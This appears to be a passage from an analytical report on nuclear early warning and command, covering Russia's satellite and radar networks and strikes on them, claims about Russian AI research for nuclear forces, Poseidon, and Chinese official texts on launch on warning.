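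The US Defense Intelligence Agency believes that Russia is developing a satellite that carries a nuclear weapon and could disable or degrade thousands of others, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026). Using the weapon might weaken Russia's own missile warning, because a nuclear explosion in space could intensify the Earth's radiation belts, which Tundra satellites regularly cross. The project may be in trouble, since Kristensen and colleagues report that a satellite apparently linked to it seemed to be spinning out of control in April 2025.

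### The radar network

Russia rebuilt its radars much more successfully. The Soviet Union had placed several near its borders, and many of these ended up in other countries. According to Podvig's archive, Russia stopped using radars in Ukraine, suspended operations at Gabala in Azerbaijan in 2012, and ended them at Balkhash in Kazakhstan by 2020. The replacement Voronezh radars stand on Russian territory. Their standard prefabricated sections make them relatively quick to build.

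The table combines Podvig's status page with his August update, *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026).

| Station | Radars | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Olenegorsk, near Murmansk | Dnepr (Soviet-era), Voronezh-DM1 | Uncertain for both; the newer one may be unfinished |
| Pechora, northern Russia | Daryal (Soviet-era) | Operational |
| Vorkuta, in the Arctic | Voronezh-VP, Voronezh-SM | Operational |
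| Lekhtusi, near St Petersburg | Voronezh-M | Operational |
| Kaliningrad | Voronezh-DM | Operational |
| Baranovichi, Belarus | Volga (Soviet-era) | Operational |
| Armavir, southern Russia | Two Voronezh-DM | Apparently damaged in 2024; may not have resumed work |
| Orsk, near Kazakhstan | Voronezh-M | Reportedly attacked in 2024; damage unclear |
| Barnaul, Siberia | Voronezh-DM | Operational |
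| Yeniseysk, Siberia | Voronezh-DM | Operational |
| Mishelevka, near Irkutsk | Dnepr (Soviet-era), two Voronezh-VP | Operational |
| Sevastopol, Crimea | Voronezh-SM | Possibly planned |

Ryabikhin writes that the ground radars operate in the VHF and UHF bands, which together run from 30 megahertz to 3 gigahertz. In a radar's name, M stands for metre waves (VHF) and DM for decimetre waves (UHF). For an antenna of a given size, a radar that uses shorter waves can measure a target's direction more precisely.

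These radars need a direct line of sight, so the curve of the Earth limits their range however powerful they are. A radar on the ground can detect a missile at height *h* no farther away than √(2*Rh* + *h*²), where *R* is the Earth's radius (about 6,370 kilometres). A missile 200 kilometres up becomes visible at about 1,600 kilometres. At a height of 1,200 kilometres, a typical peak for an intercontinental missile, the limit is about 4,100 kilometres. Real ranges may be shorter, and Podvig cautions that the fans on his radar map do not necessarily show detection range.

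Podvig wrote in December 2016 that radar coverage would have no gaps, because three more radars were about to begin duty. Hendrickx agreed in 2021 that the network covered every potential direction of attack, which the Soviet network never did. Both assessments predate the strike on Armavir. If both radars there are still out of action, the most likely gap is to the south and south-west, unless neighbouring stations overlap enough to cover it. An attack from the United States would mostly come over the Arctic, where Russia has several other radars.

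Russia can also use radars built for other purposes. The large Don-2N radar of Moscow's missile defence contributes to early warning, as does a radar at Chekhov, near Moscow, that began monitoring space in 2023. Hendrickx also mentions the Konteyner over-the-horizon radars.

### From a detection to the leaders

Hendrickx believes that Tundra satellites, unlike the Soviet ones, have enough computing power to do much of the data processing on board. The satellites transmit to the eastern centre near Komsomolsk-on-Amur and to Serpukhov-15, south-west of Moscow, where Petrov was on duty in 1983. The two centres process the data further and send it to the warning system's command centre at Solnechnogorsk, near Moscow.

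Software compares radar detections with a catalogue of known objects in orbit. Ryabikhin credits the catalogue with reducing false alarms, presumably because a falling satellite or rocket stage could otherwise look like a warhead. Russia uses the same radars to track objects in low orbit, so the check is not fully independent. A radar that measured positions wrongly could corrupt both the track and the catalogue entry.

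According to Ryabikhin, the threat level then goes up the chain of command without the duty officer's approval. The officer's own report, including any objection, travels over a separate channel, so recipients may have to reconcile two messages. In the American chain, an operator releases the report. The Russian arrangement is therefore faster, but no one can stop a bad warning at the source.

Ryabikhin also writes that operators can influence the results of the automatic calculation but rarely need to decide anything. Since he insists that the process needs people, he probably means that officers keep the system running and step in when something looks wrong, but a normal warning does not wait for their consent. A written crew procedure would settle whether an officer has to confirm a warning, but without one, Ryabikhin is the only source for the claim that none does.

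Officers higher up have more authority. Since December 2014 the National Defence Command and Control Centre has included a nuclear section, which manages the use of nuclear weapons once the leadership has decided. Ryabikhin describes the leaders' Kazbek briefcases as a way to send permission out but does not explain how a warning reaches the president. In his account, the first step that requires human action is when the leaders enter their codes.

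Hendrickx reports that NPO Impuls, which supplies automated command systems to the Strategic Rocket Forces, signed a contract to work on EKS in 2007. Some sources also give the full name of EKS as a system for "Detection and Battle Management", because its satellites may relay military communications as well as watch for missiles. If so, the same satellite could carry both a warning and a launch order. Sharing a satellite would not let a warning trigger a launch order, and some of NPO Impuls's work seems to concern protecting the data links. But the air gap Sethi recommends between warning and launch commands would then depend partly on how engineers wrote the software.

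Tundra also carries a second instrument, probably to detect nuclear explosions. A 2013 Russian paper described plans to connect such instruments with the Strategic Rocket Forces' ground-based detectors. A command post could learn from sensors like these that warheads had landed on Russia, one of the three conditions in Hoffman's account of Perimeter. Hendrickx reports no link between these sensors and Perimeter.

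### What modernization changed

Modernization has improved the sensors and moved more of the early judgement into software. The satellites process more of their own data. The Voronezh radars have what Ryabikhin calls an "open architecture", which should make it easier to replace parts or programs without rebuilding a station. He also describes plans to add new information technology to the command posts and to make the system able to track new types of target.

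Oko, Tundra's predecessor, already sorted missiles from harmless events automatically, without the operator's visual channel. If the anonymous source who spoke to TASS was right, Tundra adds automatic tracking and impact prediction. It may therefore need fewer people, but neither Ryabikhin nor Hendrickx gives crew numbers, and a smaller crew could still have the same right to object.

Ryabikhin's description of how the software improves fits rules written by engineers much better than machine learning. He says specialists model what an enemy might do, write algorithms to recognise it, and then revise the algorithms and add data as they gain experience. In one case, the sun behaved in different ways, and "our algorithm struggled with that for some time". Some of the newer equipment could still include a learned model, but neither he nor Hendrickx describes one. The warning system is therefore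 much better evidence of automation at levels 1 and 2 than of AI.

Ryabikhin admits that this approach has a weakness, because he thinks it is impossible to foresee everything that can distort a result and write it into an algorithm. Past malfunctions came from staff mistakes, natural phenomena that nobody had studied well enough to include in the rules, and ignorance of other countries' missiles and habits. He adds that emergencies and deliberate provocations can also distort a result.

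He also thinks that isolation from the internet protects the launch network well, but that the warning system is "quite open to cyber-attack". So an intruder who could not send a launch order might still be able to affect what the leaders believe.

### Attacks on the radars

On 23 May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked the radar station at Armavir. Podvig judges that they damaged both radars, and in an August 2026 post he wrote that he still did not know whether either was working again. His status page lists both as operational, but the post is the better source because it discusses the attack directly. Reports also described an attack on the radar at Orsk on 26 May, but it is unclear whether the site was damaged.

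Podvig's August 2026 update mentions no later strike on a missile warning radar, but Ukraine has continued to attack other kinds of radar. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 24, 2026* (2026) relays a Ukrainian commander's report of strikes on air-surveillance radars in the Rostov region and occupied Crimea. Those radars detect aircraft and drones, so losing them does not affect Russia's ability to detect ballistic missiles, though it could affect Russia's ability to assess a massive air attack of the kind described in the 2024 decree.

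An attack on a warning radar for local military reasons could look like the start of a nuclear strike, because an enemy planning one would want to disable the radars first. In 2019, Ryabikhin mentioned a proposal to state in Russia's military doctrine that an attack on the warning system would count as a sign of imminent nuclear attack. He was relieved that the final version left it out. Russia's restraint after Armavir suggests that its leaders took into account that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was already striking many targets inside Russia.

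### Warning with a weak satellite layer

Dual phenomenology works only when both layers are working. Under the same illustrative error rates as before, each layer raises ten false alarms a year and detects 99% of real attacks. If the satellites covered a launch area only half the time, both layers could confirm only about 49% of attacks from it. Commanders who insisted on two confirmations would miss the rest. If they accepted the radars alone whenever the satellites were absent, they would face about five false alarms a year, compared with one in a century when both layers always have to agree. The real error rates are secret, and the catalogue of space objects should lower them, but commanders face this choice whenever a system loses one of its two layers.

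Two radars can replace some of the missing evidence. If stations hundreds of kilometres apart report matching tracks, a broken receiver at one of them is an unlikely cause. But a second radar provides the same kind of evidence as the first. The same cloud of debris could produce false tracks on both, and the same software may process both reports.

Podvig thinks that losing the satellites is not necessarily cause for alarm, because Russia relies on them less than the United States relies on its own. His view fits Russia's experience in 2015, when it kept a nuclear force on alert with almost no satellite warning and far fewer new radars than it has now. In an older article in the journal *Science & Global Security*, he judged that Russia would probably be unable to rebuild its early warning. He has since been proved wrong about the radars, but less so about the satellites so far.

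How much warning time satellites add over radars is also in dispute. Ryabikhin puts it at about a minute, and RussianSpaceWeb, a site about the Russian space programme, gives a similar figure. This looks too low for missiles launched from the American interior, which would fly thousands of kilometres before a radar on Russian territory could detect them. It is more plausible for missiles launched from submarines nearer to Russia, and Hendrickx notes that satellites add little warning of some launches from the Atlantic. A weak satellite layer therefore shortens Russia's warning of launches from American silos more than its warning of launches from nearby submarines.

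According to RussianSpaceWeb, Tundra satellites can track a missile, so they could give warning without waiting for a radar, though using satellites and radars together would make both less prone to error. Good satellites could let Russia launch sooner or check a warning more carefully. Without them, it can do less of either, and its leaders would probably have to give more weight to the political situation and the size of the apparent attack. Ryabikhin argues that a single warhead landing on Russian territory would not justify a massive response, because the launch might be an accident, a terrorist act or a non-nuclear attack.

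The threat level also depends on how the software handles a missing satellite report. If it counts the lack of a report from a broken satellite as evidence that nothing was launched, it may assign too low a threat level to a real attack. If it ignores the gap, a radar track alone might produce a threat level that once required both radar and satellite detection. A duty officer who knew the satellite was down could explain this over the separate channel, but the automatic message would already be on its way.

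## Weighing Russian military research on AI in nuclear forces

Ryabikhin describes a warning system that runs on rules engineers wrote. Russian officers and military scientists have also written for years about what AI could do for the country's nuclear forces, and Western analysts often cite their articles as signs of what Russia is building. But a journal article shows only that someone proposed or modelled something, not that the missile forces adopted it.

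The best English-language guide to this literature is an annotated bibliography, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), from the European Leadership Network, a think tank. The network credits the analysis to Oleg Shakirov, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University. It commissioned similar bibliographies on China, France and Britain, with funding from the US State Department. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) writes that most published work concerns the United States and that little is public about Russia, China, France or Britain.

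Shakirov drew mainly on Russian military journals for support functions, early warning and command, and mainly on international-relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. The two groups of authors overlap only occasionally. Military authors ask practical questions, such as whether software can sort radar data faster than an operator. International-relations authors focus more on diplomacy. Karasev (2020), of a Moscow research institute, treats AI in nuclear command as one of the problems facing arms control. Secrecy may prevent an officer who knows the equipment from describing it. A diplomatic scholar can write more freely but probably knows less about it.

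The Russian definition of AI is also very broad. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, cites the definition in the encyclopaedia of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which covers any system that imitates human perception and reasoning in military affairs. It includes both neural networks, which learn from data, and expert systems, which apply knowledge that specialists have entered. Saltini writes that this older, rule-based kind of AI has been part of nuclear command since the Cold War. So a Russian officer can truthfully write that the missile forces use AI even if none of their software learns from data.

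The authors' seniority varies too. NATO Defense College quotes General Zarudnitskiy, head of the General Staff Academy, who wants self-learning AI for uses ranging from weapons management to strategic forecasting. *Model of the Functioning of a System for Commanding Troops and Weapons* (Meshcheryakov, 2020), by contrast, is a conference abstract by a cadet at the Strategic Rocket Forces academy. Papers from that academy aren't necessarily about nuclear forces. Yampolsky and Golovin list it and the aircraft maker Sukhoi as their employers, but their paper, *Current Issues in Automating the Management of Materiel Supply*, is about aircraft maintenance.

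### Supplying mobile missile units

One of the more specific papers comes from the Strategic Rocket Forces academy. In 2015 Isayev, Filatov, Fyodorov and Grevtsov published a model for automating the supply of units that operate intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers. These units are hard to supply because they leave their bases and keep moving so that an enemy can't find them. Isayev and his colleagues wanted an automated system to manage the units' supplies in peace and war. Presumably it would collect reports of what each unit had and needed, process them, and help a supply officer decide what to send.

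Stefanovich reports the expected benefits in general terms: better control, more stable communications under jamming, and much less information to transmit. A summary of Shakirov's bibliography, posted on the study site Knowt, gives second-hand figures. According to these figures, the whole management cycle would be 1.9 times faster, with information processing 2.8 times faster on average and decisions 1.3 times faster. An order would be twice as likely to get through in nuclear or electronic warfare.

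Most of the gain would come from faster data processing. If the cycle consisted only of processing and deciding, these figures imply that processing originally took about 59% of the time and that speeding it up accounts for about four-fifths of the saving. The claimed doubling of the probability that orders get through is possible only if no more than half were getting through before. These were probably orders about supplies, which are much less urgent than launch orders.

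This is level 2 automation of a supply service, which is far removed from a launch decision. Neither Stefanovich nor Knowt mentions any connection with targets, codes or sending launch orders. Neither describes a learned model, although Stefanovich discusses the paper as an example of AI. The improvements are estimates from a mathematical model, and neither account reports a field trial.

Supply software could still affect nuclear forces indirectly. It would need data on roughly where the launchers were, so an intruder might use it to find them. A false entry could also make a commander think a working launcher was out of action. The European Leadership Network recommends that governments examine how AI in support systems could affect functions critical to nuclear command.

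In a 2018 conference abstract, Gaivoronsky, Kartunin and Voytsekhovsky use a neural network to predict how much working life remains in the components of a missile system. Such predictions would be useful to a force that keeps extending the service life of old missiles. Stefanovich writes that a full-scale experiment on air-conditioning equipment confirmed the method. The result may not transfer to missiles, because air conditioners break down often enough to provide plenty of examples, while missile components may sit unused for years.

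Some equipment for guarding missile sites is further along. According to Knowt, the Dym-2 system at launch sites for Yars and Avangard missiles has thermal cameras and remotely controlled weapons, and can work with or without an operator. Researchers also want neural networks to help such systems tell friend from foe. A system that could shoot intruders without an operator would be a serious step in automation, but it would have no role in deciding whether to launch the missiles.

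### Early warning and command

The most direct evidence of AI in early warning comes from RTI, the company that makes the radars. In January 2020 its chief executive, Pavel Laptayev, told TASS that RTI planned to add "artificial intelligence (AI) elements" to the radars' electronics. He said the company would finish the overall upgrade plan that year and then begin research and development for each station. In February 2021, TASS reported that the radars would get these elements but would not start "thinking".

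These reports are stronger evidence than a general article about future war because they name the equipment and its maker. But they describe a plan and leave unclear what the AI would do. One clue comes from Yury Anoshko, the head of a Russian radar company. Knowt reports that he would use AI for mathematical work and diagnosing faults in a station, but would leave decisions based on warning data to people because a software error could have irreversible consequences. He cited the film *Terminator* as a warning. Andrei Zhuravlev's proposal is more ambitious, with neural networks processing radar images because people can no longer keep up with the volume, but it would still mostly be level 1 automation.

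Sergei Suchkov, head of the main missile warning centre, described how the system detected a North Korean launch in March 2022. According to an extract from *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, the radars and command posts detect the launch, but staff make the final decision on whether it is valid after analysing the missile's flight. This seems to contradict Ryabikhin, who writes that the system sends threat levels up the chain of command without the duty officer's approval. Both could be right if the automatic message goes out while officers are still analysing the launch. Suchkov may also have been describing the routine for a launch that did not threaten Russia, when there is more time. His example suggests that people have some part in validating a warning, but it doesn't establish that they could stop one during an attack.

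Russian military authors writing about command mostly want AI to advise. Stefanovich suggests that machine learning could combine data from several sources, help move forces out of the way of an attack and plan retaliation. According to Knowt, Igor Fazletdinov argues that no level of AI should exclude people from controlling nuclear weapons. Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, rejects the idea that better AI will make human duty shifts unnecessary.

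Stefanovich also writes that elements of AI already support management decisions about the nuclear forces, but he names no operational system that does this. His two detailed examples are the supply model and the air-conditioning experiment. He says that Perimeter always keeps a person in the chain, but he considers full automation of a retaliatory strike technically feasible. He thinks that handing authority to machines "may well return to the agenda" if relations between the nuclear powers deteriorate rapidly. He is more worried that officers will rely entirely on a machine's conclusions, a concern Luzin shares.

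### Testing the CNA claim

The most influential Western account is *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), a CNA study for the Pentagon's AI centre by Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues. They write that the Russian military sees autonomy and AI as "key to buttressing the credibility of its nuclear deterrent". They list the military's further aims as better early warning, a reliable second strike and the ability to defeat American missile defences.

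Their reasoning starts from a Russian fear that the United States might destroy much of Russia's arsenal with a first strike and then use missile defences to stop the few missiles that remained. Russian planners also worry that better satellites could find their mobile launchers, the part of their force most likely to survive. Anything that helped Russia detect an attack earlier or keep more missiles intact would therefore make its threat of retaliation more credible. This argument makes sense, but the Russian military may not have adopted it as a reason to use AI.

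The sentence about credibility has no footnote of its own. In the surrounding passage on AI, Edmonds and colleagues rely mainly on four Russian sources. One is Stefanovich's article, which describes AI for early warning mostly as a prospect. He argues that AI could strengthen the ability to retaliate, which is close to the CNA claim, but he is a civilian researcher giving his own view. Two others are news reports, the TASS report on the radars and one from the Regnum news agency on the National Defence Command and Control Centre. Edmonds and colleagues write in one place that the centre "could employ" AI and in another that it "purportedly uses" it.

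In a January 2021 article in the General Staff's journal *Military Thought*, three colonels, Galkin, Polyandra and Stepanov, argue that Russia needs AI to analyse the political and military situation and support decisions on using nuclear weapons, while leaving the final decision to people. The article is good evidence that some officers want AI to advise on nuclear use, but weaker evidence of a policy, because professional journals also publish proposals that the ministry never adopts. Edmonds and colleagues point out that the colonels discussed an American proposal for a "dead hand" without mentioning that the head of the Pentagon's AI centre had publicly rejected the idea in 2019.

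The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that some Russian specialists think AI could improve warning and help leaders plan retaliation, and that a radar maker planned to use some form of it. Edmonds and colleagues infer that the Russian military as a whole considers AI "key" to deterrence. They acknowledge that they relied heavily on Russian news reports for the military chapter and that many people who write about AI don't necessarily understand it.

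Later accounts added little evidence. Defense One's *Russia Is Accelerating Its Own Link-Everything Network* reported that Russia "may try" to put AI into nuclear command to convince the United States that a first strike would fail. Fox News later cited Samuel Bendett's view that combining AI with nuclear command was at the top of Russia's list, but Bendett co-wrote the CNA study, so this is not independent confirmation. Shakirov and the CNA study also share a source, Stefanovich.

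The study cites a December 2019 claim by Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, that Russia had built a system to predict armed conflicts from a database of past ones. He said it would act as an "alarm clock" when, for instance, the ships, aircraft and missiles gathering in a region resembled those used against Yugoslavia, and would also recommend a response. If the system works as Shoigu described, it is level 2 automation that could influence how leaders interpret a missile warning. But there are few major wars to learn from, and an exercise or a show of force can involve many of the same ships and aircraft. Edmonds and colleagues found little reporting on how the system works.

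### What the war in Ukraine changed

Five years after the CNA study, much more is known about the command software Russia actually uses. CSIS finds that the war in Ukraine led Russia to shift its effort from the single digital loop it had long tried to build toward smaller programs that solve specific battlefield problems. One of them, Glaz/Groza, converts a drone operator's image of a target into coordinates and calculates how artillery should fire at it. This has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes.

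CSIS blames organisation more than technology for the failure of the larger project. State research institutes that are good at building missiles are poor at modern software, and developers often begin work without fully knowing what users need. Officials still collect much of that information on paper questionnaires. Luzin adds that automating whole command processes remains theoretical, and warns that a unified system could overload the top levels of command with information. In autumn 2020, the national command centre in Moscow directly managed the movement of Russian peacekeepers from their base to an airfield.

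CSIS does not discuss nuclear command, so we can only infer the implications for it. Because Russia has failed to connect its whole army, it is less likely to have quietly built a single AI system running from warning satellites to missile launchers. But that failure doesn't show that the existing nuclear network works badly. The nuclear network has far fewer users and sends a small number of standard messages, and according to Luzin, automated control began alongside the Soviet missile programme in the 1950s. The network could therefore be highly automated even though it is old and narrow.

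The methods that work in Ukraine also depend on a huge supply of data. CSIS cites a Russian officer who said the army struck roughly 300 targets a day, and the ministry now collects drone video to train AI models. One day of drone strikes produces more examples than Russia's warning satellites collected in their first four years. Krivoruchko said the satellites had detected 200 launches by the end of 2019.

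Some of the technology may still transfer to nuclear forces. Russian specialists rate their AI for images, signals and sensor fusion at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, but AI for analysing text at 1 to 3. If those ratings are roughly right, learned models are more likely to enter nuclear forces through radar signal processing than through software that reads intelligence reports and recommends a response. A classifier that can identify tanks would still need new data and separate testing before anyone could trust it with missile warning.

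### Poseidon and the decision to launch

Poseidon looks like better evidence that Russia is willing to let machines make nuclear decisions. It is a large, nuclear-powered underwater drone, similar to a torpedo, that would carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. In 2021, Edmonds and colleagues listed it as still in development and described it as a retaliatory weapon for the Belgorod submarine.

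They call Poseidon autonomous but say it is unclear whether it uses machine learning. Poseidon might need complex navigation to follow the sea floor closely, but planning a route across an open ocean is fairly simple. The only role they list for AI or autonomy in Poseidon and four other new Russian nuclear weapons is "guidance." One of these weapons is Avangard, a glide vehicle that a missile carries to high speed. Its designer says the vehicle plans its own path before launch and that even the Russians launching it don't know the route.

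Poseidon shows that Russia is willing to let a machine carry a nuclear warhead and choose its route for days. This is a real form of delegation, but it does not show that a machine could launch the warhead. An ordinary ballistic missile also flies without a crew once someone has launched it, but Poseidon would travel for much longer. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, it would take 60 hours to cover 6,000 kilometres, which gives navigation errors more time to build up and creates a problem if leaders change their minds.

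Poseidon may make automatic launch less attractive. If Russia trusted it to survive an attack and get past missile defences, leaders would have less reason to launch everything within minutes of a warning. Poseidon's Russian critics have other concerns. According to Knowt, Tselitskiy fears an underwater arms race, and Dvorkin doubts that the weapon adds much to Russia's existing deterrent.

The assessment would change if Russia planned to leave armed Poseidons waiting at sea. Radio signals penetrate seawater poorly, so engineers would have to decide what a waiting drone should do if it lost contact. A drone programmed to attack after a long loss of contact, or after its own sensors detected nuclear explosions, would be at level 4. Neither Stefanovich nor Edmonds and colleagues describe such a rule. Evidence of such a rule would reveal far more about Russia's willingness to automate launch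 than anything known about how Poseidon navigates.

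## Reading Chinese official texts on early warning and rapid response

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, whereas Russia's published policy allows its president to do so. For most of the time since that test, China's leaders planned to retaliate after an attack had landed. This plan required little early warning, because the explosions would confirm the attack.

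The way China stored its weapons made warning even less useful. *Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (Hooda, 2020) describes a land-based force that kept its warheads apart from its missiles, with most of the warheads in tunnels in Taibai County in central China. In peacetime each missile base held only a few warheads at a time. On a second level of alert, trains and trucks would carry warheads to the missile brigades, and on a third the launch units would be ready to fire. An intercontinental missile's half-hour flight is far too short for a warhead to cross China by rail, so even a perfect warning satellite could not have helped this force launch before impact.

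The strategy, which Hooda calls "assured retaliation", required only that some weapons survive. Suppose, for illustration, that China had 20 missiles able to reach the United States and that each had an independent 10% chance of surviving a surprise attack. The chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and few presidents would attack at those odds. But if better satellites and more accurate weapons cut each missile's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one survived would fall to about 33%, even without American missile defences.

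China could then build more missiles, since with 300 the chance would be back above 99%. Or it could launch its missiles before the attack landed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Military Strategy* reports that Chinese strategists described the same two options. They expected a much larger force to have serious drawbacks, above all diplomatic ones. The second option, launch on warning, would require an early warning system, forces on alert and perhaps upgraded missiles.

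### Cold War radars

China built warning radars during the Cold War. The best known was a large phased-array radar, a type that steers its beam electronically, on a mountainside near Xuanhua, north-west of Beijing. China built it in the 1970s as part of a missile defence programme, and it faced the Soviet Union. Some in the Chinese military were also interested in launch on warning in the 1970s and 1980s, but there is much less public evidence of this than of the radar.

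The interest probably lapsed because China had no warning satellites and crews had to fuel its long-range missiles before launch, which generally took longer than any warning would have lasted. The government ended the missile defence programme in the early 1980s, when it was moving money from the military to the economy. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, the leaders also judged the force of the 1980s sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and then stopped building.

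### Textbooks and white papers

Since then, China has published two very different kinds of text on early warning. One kind is the white paper, which the State Council Information Office, the government's publicity office, issues in Chinese and English. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump’s Approach to Arms Control* (2019) describes the defence white papers as meant for an international audience.

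*The Science of Military Strategy* is a title shared by several military textbooks. The Academy of Military Sciences, a research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published one in December 2013. Kulacki (2015), in *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy*, writes that 35 scholars produced it to educate Chinese officers. The 2020 book of the same name comes from the PLA National Defense University and serves as a study reference for senior officers. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, mistakenly credits both books to the Academy, which makes differences between the two institutions look like a change in the Academy's views.

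Specialists disagree about whether defense white papers or textbooks carry more authority. In *The 2015 Chinese Defense White Paper on Strategy in Perspective*, Blasko (2015) describes the white papers as official statements of government policy. In *Special Issue on 2015 Defense White Paper on Military Strategy* (2015), the China Brief editors who published his article wrote that the 2015 white paper seemed intended mainly for foreigners, and they therefore considered it less authoritative than the 2013 textbook.

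A white paper commits the Chinese government to a position, and foreign diplomats can quote it back to Beijing. A military textbook makes no such commitment, but it is a better guide to what officers learn, and Kulacki finds the 2013 book more candid for that reason. According to Cheng, Kulacki has also warned that such military texts do not necessarily reflect the views of China's leaders, who would give any order to launch.

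The table compares the wording of these texts. The 2013 translation is from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015), and the 2020 line is as Cheng quotes it. The white paper wording is from the official English versions, Xinhua's *China's Military Strategy* (2015) and the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025).

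| Text | Kind | Wording on warning or speed | Launch before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science of Military Strategy*, 2013 | Academy textbook | "constructing strategic early warning and rapid response capability" | Allowed after a confirmed enemy launch |
| Defence white paper, May 2015 | Government paper | "improve strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid reaction" | Not mentioned |
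| *Science of Military Strategy*, 2020 | University textbook | "maintains a relatively high alert state at ordinary times" | Not mentioned, according to Cheng |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | Government paper | "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response" | Not mentioned |

### The 2013 passage

Only the 2013 textbook openly discusses launching before impact. It says China may, "when conditions are prepared and when necessary", launch quickly after confirming that an enemy has fired nuclear missiles at it and before their warheads explode. It adds that this is consistent with no first use and would spare China's nuclear forces great losses.

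The passage uses the verb "can", so it describes an option, much as Russia's decree does. The phrase about conditions suggests that the Academy's scholars did not think China could do this in 2013. Elsewhere they recommend building the early warning it would need, but a reader of Kulacki's paper alone could miss this because his version of the sentence omits the words on strategic early warning. Those words appear in the Chinese original and in the fuller excerpts that the Union of Concerned Scientists published separately.

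The Chinese condition is stricter than the Russian one because it requires the missiles to be nuclear, which sensors alone cannot confirm. The launch site can help, since the United States arms its silo-based missiles only with nuclear warheads. But the Academy's scholars also feared that the United States would attack China's nuclear missiles with long-range conventional weapons, and they ruled out using nuclear weapons to deter conventional attack. During such an attack, a warning system might not show whether the condition for a Chinese response had been met.

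In the Chinese sentence, the verb for "confirm" also has no stated subject, so the confirmation could come from an officer, the leadership or a computer whose output people accept.

The passage fits awkwardly with the rest of the book. The book's principle is "striking only after the enemy has struck", as quoted in an article from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. The book also calls for limited retaliation against cities to shock the enemy into stopping, with some weapons held in reserve, and acknowledges that timing matters less in attacks on cities. Kulacki sees launch on warning as the army's answer, if one proves necessary, to the fear that an enemy first strike would destroy too much of its small force. He points out that the book never discusses false or ambiguous warnings, technical faults or poor judgement.

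### What the later texts repeat and leave out

The 2015 white paper made better early warning a published government aim, but it doesn't connect warning with launching missiles. It also lists strategic early warning among the air force's capabilities, alongside air and missile defence. Warning can help interceptors find their targets, give leaders time to reach a shelter and let mobile launchers scatter. A state could want warning for these purposes and still intend to launch only after the first explosion.

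The list in the 2025 paper is almost the same. "Rapid reaction" is now "rapid response", which may only be a translator's choice. The 2019 defence paper also largely repeated the nuclear language of 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 2025 list is therefore weak evidence of a new decision, but *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, reports that observers think the wording suggests China is moving toward a faster launch posture.

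The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* more cautiously finds that China's paper touches on a more responsive force without confirming what American intelligence claims about it. Its later article, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, applies the same judgement to the Pentagon's December 2025 report. That report claims that China is making progress toward an "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese term for a posture close to launch on warning.

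The 2025 paper describes the command of nuclear forces as highly centralised, under a "streamlined and efficient process", with units following the orders of the Central Military Commission, the body that controls China's armed forces. "Streamlined" could refer to software, but it could equally refer to a short chain of command. Hooda describes a "skip echelon" feature that lets launch units receive orders directly from Rocket Force headquarters. This resembles Russia's direct link to its launchers and is level 3 automation at most. The 2025 paper's paragraphs on nuclear policy do not mention automation or AI.

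The paper also claims that strict rules and technical safeguards prevent any "unauthorized or accidental launch". That claim does not cover a launch that leaders authorize because of a false alarm.

Cheng notes that the National Defense University's 2020 textbook omits the passage on launching before impact from the Academy's 2013 text. She infers that China wants faster forces but does not want to commit itself to launching before impact. A simpler explanation is that the University did not have to repeat the Academy's text. The sentence she quotes is about how quickly crews can launch after receiving an order, and they would need the same speed if the order came after the first explosions.

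Comparing editions within the university's own series gives firmer evidence. Cheng cites American Air Force researchers who found that the 2020 edition dropped the 2017 edition's references to limits on China's nuclear forces. But omissions have misled readers before. China's 2013 defence white paper did not mention no first use, which James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment cited as one of several signs that China might be abandoning the policy. Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese major general, replied that the paper simply had a different format from earlier ones. The 2015 paper included the pledge again.

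### Does launch on warning fit no first use?

The Chinese argument that launching on warning complies with no first use is that a nuclear weapon has been used once it is launched, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. On this view, a defender who fires ten minutes later is still second, even though nothing has exploded yet. According to Cheng, engineers at the Rocket Force's university also define early warning counterstrike as a response to an enemy's first strike. The 2025 white paper's promise of "striking only after being attacked" is compatible with this argument if a missile in flight counts as an attack.

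At least one senior Chinese official disagreed. Cheng reports that Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that launch on warning would violate China's no-first-use pledge. Hooda also mentions the ministry's call for all nuclear states to abandon the practice. Cheng and Hooda both cite the same 2019 article by Kulacki, so their accounts count as one piece of evidence. Fu had more standing to interpret the pledge than the Academy's scholars did, since he spoke for the ministry. But he may have been more interested in criticising the United States and Russia than in restricting China's own plans.

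A false alarm is a more serious problem for the Chinese argument. The 2013 passage requires a confirmed attack, but before impact leaders can confirm only a warning. If that warning is wrong, China would carry out a nuclear first strike while believing it was retaliating.

How often this would happen depends on the sensors and on how likely a real attack is. In the earlier illustration, two independent sensors that must agree raise one false alarm a century and together confirm 98% of real attacks. If real attacks came once in a thousand years, about ten of every eleven confirmed alarms would be false. In a crisis with a 1% chance of attack in a given week, a confirmed alarm that week would have about a 98% chance of being real.

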